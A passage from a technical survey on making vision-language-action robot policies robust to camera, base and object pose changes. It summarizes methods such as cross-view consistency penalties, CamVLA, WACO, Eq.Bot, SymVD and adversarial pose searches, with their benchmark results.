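Another approach does not require measuring the camera once the robot is in use. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reset the LIBERO simulator to moments from its demonstrations and rendered each one from the usual camera position and from a new one, producing 338,575 pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same physical situation, so the right action is the same for both.

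Their policy, based on π0.5, refines a random action step by step, as diffusion policies do. Let v₀ and v₁ be the directions of change it predicts from the two pictures, starting from the same partly refined action. The training objective adds a penalty for any difference between them:

ordinary training loss + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖².

This resembles the penalty that Yang and colleagues used to make photograph classifiers robust to small rotations, but here the pictures come from different viewpoints and the output is an action. The table compares training methods by success rate. The researchers blanked out the wrist camera throughout, so these success rates aren't comparable with those of policies that use it.

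| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| *LIBERO-Plus* camera data | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired pictures | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired pictures with penalty | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pictures | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement came from showing the policy more viewpoints, and the penalty added another 7.4 points with the same pictures. The last row is a control in which each picture still had its correct action in the ordinary loss, but the penalty compared pictures of different situations. The penalty therefore pushed the policy towards one average action for all those situations, much as an invariant model of the arrowhead can only output the average direction.

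The penalty makes the action invariant to camera movement but not to object movement, provided that the pictures contain enough clues to tell them apart. LIBERO's pictures usually show the arm and its surroundings, which can provide those clues. The plain table in the example provides none, so a policy trained this way would have to choose the same action in both cases and would still be wrong in one of them.

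The penalty also helped at some camera positions outside the range of the training pairs. On a real robot, the success rate from a camera position missing from the training data rose from 53.3% to 74.4%, though each of the three tasks had only ten trials per position.

### Estimating the camera's pose

CamVLA, from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, estimates the missing information from a single colour picture. One part of the model predicts how the gripper should move relative to the camera, for instance "10 centimetres towards the right of the picture". Another part predicts the rotation *R* between the camera's axes and the robot's. The program combines them as

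Δp_robot = R · Δp_camera,

where Δp is the movement, and converts the gripper's rotation in the same way. If the camera turns, the movement relative to the camera turns with the picture and *R* changes to cancel it, so the arm moves as before. If the objects turn, *R* stays the same and the arm's movement turns too. Because the output is a movement and not a position, an error in the estimated distance to the camera has no effect.

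The method still needs varied training data. In simulation, the researchers trained it with cameras every 15 degrees around the robot and tested it at angles in between. The method raised the average success rate of π0 from 33.2% to 51.4% and that of GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model, from 28.4% to 38.4%. On a real arm, they trained with five camera positions and tested with three cameras rotated around the base.

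| | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

CamVLA did better at every angle, but it was already about 16 points better before the cameras turned. Between 0 and 15 degrees, π0 lost 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it, while GR00T lost 50 without it and 48 with it. On the real robot, CamVLA seems to have improved the policies overall without making them much less sensitive to the camera's angle. Inaccurate estimates of *R* are a likely cause. According to a later paper by another group, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's pose was off by 9 degrees after a 15-degree turn.

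A robot can also learn about its camera by moving. If the gripper moves forward and its image moves sideways, the camera has probably turned. *Reflective VLA* (2026) gives the policy a record of its recent actions and what it saw afterwards, because camera geometry and robot calibration are hard to identify from a single frame. Its tests turn the main camera by up to 75 degrees to either side but hold it still during each attempt, so the policy has time to work out the change.

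### When the robot's base moves too

If a mobile robot parks 5 centimetres from its usual place, a camera fixed in the room records almost the same picture, apart from the arm. But every object has shifted 5 centimetres in the robot's coordinates, so the robot's action has to change.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, handle both kinds of movement with a program called WACO. It uses a depth image and the arm's joint angles to find *T*, the camera's pose relative to the base. If T₀ was that pose during training, and the camera has since moved by ΔC and the base by ΔB, then

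T = ΔB⁻¹ T₀ ΔC.

Many combinations of ΔC and ΔB give the same *T*, so the arm's appearance can't show which of the two moved. WACO therefore also matches the current scene to a depth image of the empty workspace, taken during setup. The table and background haven't moved, so this gives ΔC, and the equation then gives

ΔB = T₀ ΔC T⁻¹.

The program redraws the picture to undo the camera's movement, and converts the robot's reported position and its actions to undo the base's movement. The base can't leave the floor, so if ΔB includes a rise of more than 2 centimetres or a tilt of more than 2 degrees, the program treats it as a bad estimate and makes no correction.

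The table gives success rates for the public version of π0.5 under the largest shifts tested. These moved the camera by up to 10 centimetres and 10 degrees about each axis, and the base by up to 10 centimetres and 15 degrees.

| | No shift | Camera | Base | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 60.5 |
| π0.5 with WACO | 97.5 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 80.5 |

WACO helped most when the base moved. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on pictures with the gaps and distortions that redrawing creates. This version succeeded 79.0% of the time when both the camera and the base had moved, while versions that used only the arm and attributed the whole change to either the camera or the base stayed below 50%. On four real tasks, WACO raised the post-shift success rate by 36.7 points. It needs a depth camera, one initial measurement of the camera's pose and a workspace whose background doesn't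 move.

The choice of coordinates can hide this weakness in a test. LIBERO normally gives the robot's position and actions in the coordinates of the room, so the simulator gives a displaced robot its true position. With these coordinates, the largest base shift lowered π0.5's score by only 10.5 points. When Li, Han and colleagues used the robot's own coordinates, as a real arm does, the same shift lowered the score by 22 points. A declared robot task therefore has to state the action's coordinates as well as what moves.

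### Turned objects

When the objects turn and the camera and base stay still, the action should turn with the objects. The equivariant grasp networks in the section on overhead grasping have this property built in, but rebuilding a large pretrained policy that way would take a lot of resources. *Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead wraps canonicalization around an existing policy. The program makes four copies of the image, one for each quarter turn, and a small network scores how close each is to a standard orientation. The policy receives the highest-scoring copy, and the program turns the policy's action back to match the original image.

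As with the voting method for sideways photographs, this makes the whole system equivariant to quarter turns of the image, even with an ordinary scoring network, except for ties and changes at the edge of the frame.

The benefit was large for CLIPort, an older policy that picks and places objects using a view from above. With 100 demonstrations of lining up a rope, Eq.Bot raised its success rate from 62.4% to 93.6%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the rate rose only from 90.6% to 96.2%, which fits the earlier finding that symmetry helps most when data are scarce. Allowing eight rotations instead of four usually made the results slightly worse. Deng and colleagues suggest that choosing among eight orientations is harder for the scoring network.

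For OpenVLA-OFT, the average on the original LIBERO tasks rose from 96.5% to 97.7%. These tasks are a weak test of robustness to turned objects because they leave little room for improvement and don't deliberately turn the scene. The guarantee also doesn't extend to objects turned on the table, because LIBERO's main camera looks at the table from the front. Turning its picture by 90 degrees is like rolling the camera onto its side, whereas turning an object changes which of its surfaces the camera sees.

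Eq.Bot also treats every turn of the picture as a turn of the objects. In the opening example, it would correctly turn the grasp if the screwdriver had turned, but it would wrongly do the same if only the camera had turned, so it can't replace a method that tracks the camera.

*SymVD* (Choi, Kim and Han, 2026) transfers part of what a large policy has learned to a small network that is equivariant to quarter turns. The small network (the student) learns partly by trial and error and partly by copying the large policy, a fine-tuned OpenVLA (the teacher). Plain copying causes a conflict because the teacher isn't equivariant. It may handle an object well at one angle and badly at another, while the student has to treat both angles alike.

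Choi and colleagues resolve this by averaging the difference between the student's and the teacher's actions over the four quarter turns. A horizontal movement averages to zero, like the arrowhead's four directions. Quarter turns don't change vertical movement, the change in the gripper's angle, or the opening and closing of the gripper, so these remain in the average. The student therefore copies only these and learns the horizontal direction from its own attempts. As the student improves, the program also gives less weight to copying.

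In simulated block pulling and drawer opening, the student outperformed its teacher, while an ordinary network that copied the whole action did not. SymVD also did best on seven tasks with weaker teachers. On some of them, an equivariant student that copied whole actions was no better than an ordinary student, so the symmetry helped reliably only when the training signal respected it. These results are average rewards, so they don't show how the student performs at its worst orientation. Much of the gain may come from the trial-and-error training, which the teacher didn't have.

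### Searching for the worst object pose

Most of these tests move the camera or the objects at random or use a fixed list of changes, so they measure average success. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for object rotations that make a policy fail. The search tries ten rotations in simulation, shifts towards the most harmful ones and repeats this up to 50 times. It needs no access to the policy's internals.

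The search scores a rotation partly by how much it changes the policy's actions. A good policy should change its actions when an object turns, so this measure would be wrong on its own, and the program adds a much larger reward if the task fails. The table gives average failure rates in percent, so lower is better.

| | Original pose | Random rotation | Searched rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
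| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 | 88.0 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 |

π0.5 looks clearly better than the other three policies with random rotations, but with searched rotations it is about as bad as UniVLA and worse than OpenVLA-OFT. On the spatial-relations tasks, its failure rate was 18% with random rotations and 98% with searched ones. Spreading the search's final choices ten times more widely brought the rate down to 18%, which suggests that the worst rotations lie close together and that random testing would seldom find them.

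The search could rotate an object into any orientation, including onto its side. Some of these poses may leave the gripper nothing to hold or make the task impossible, so the figures probably overstate how badly the policies choose their actions. But at least some of the failures were avoidable. When Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on the harmful rotations, its failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% under searched rotations and rose only from 4.0% to 5.0% in the original poses.

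Later searches vary the objects' positions as well as their orientations, and look for many different failures instead of a single worst case. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains a simple model on the results so far to predict which arrangements will fail, then tests the likeliest ones. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the table into a grid of 25 by 25 squares and looks for failures in each, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one bad corner. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses the same family of methods to generate whole test environments.

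None of the camera results above comes from a search for harmful viewpoints. Success rates such as 94.5% for AnyCamVLA and 87.2% for consistent actions across views are averages over random or preset camera positions. In object recognition, viewpoints found by searching for harmful ones caused far more errors than random viewpoints did, and the same is likely for robots. A search over camera positions would have to keep the objects and enough of the arm in view. Otherwise, it could find viewpoints that cause failures only because they hide what the policy needs.
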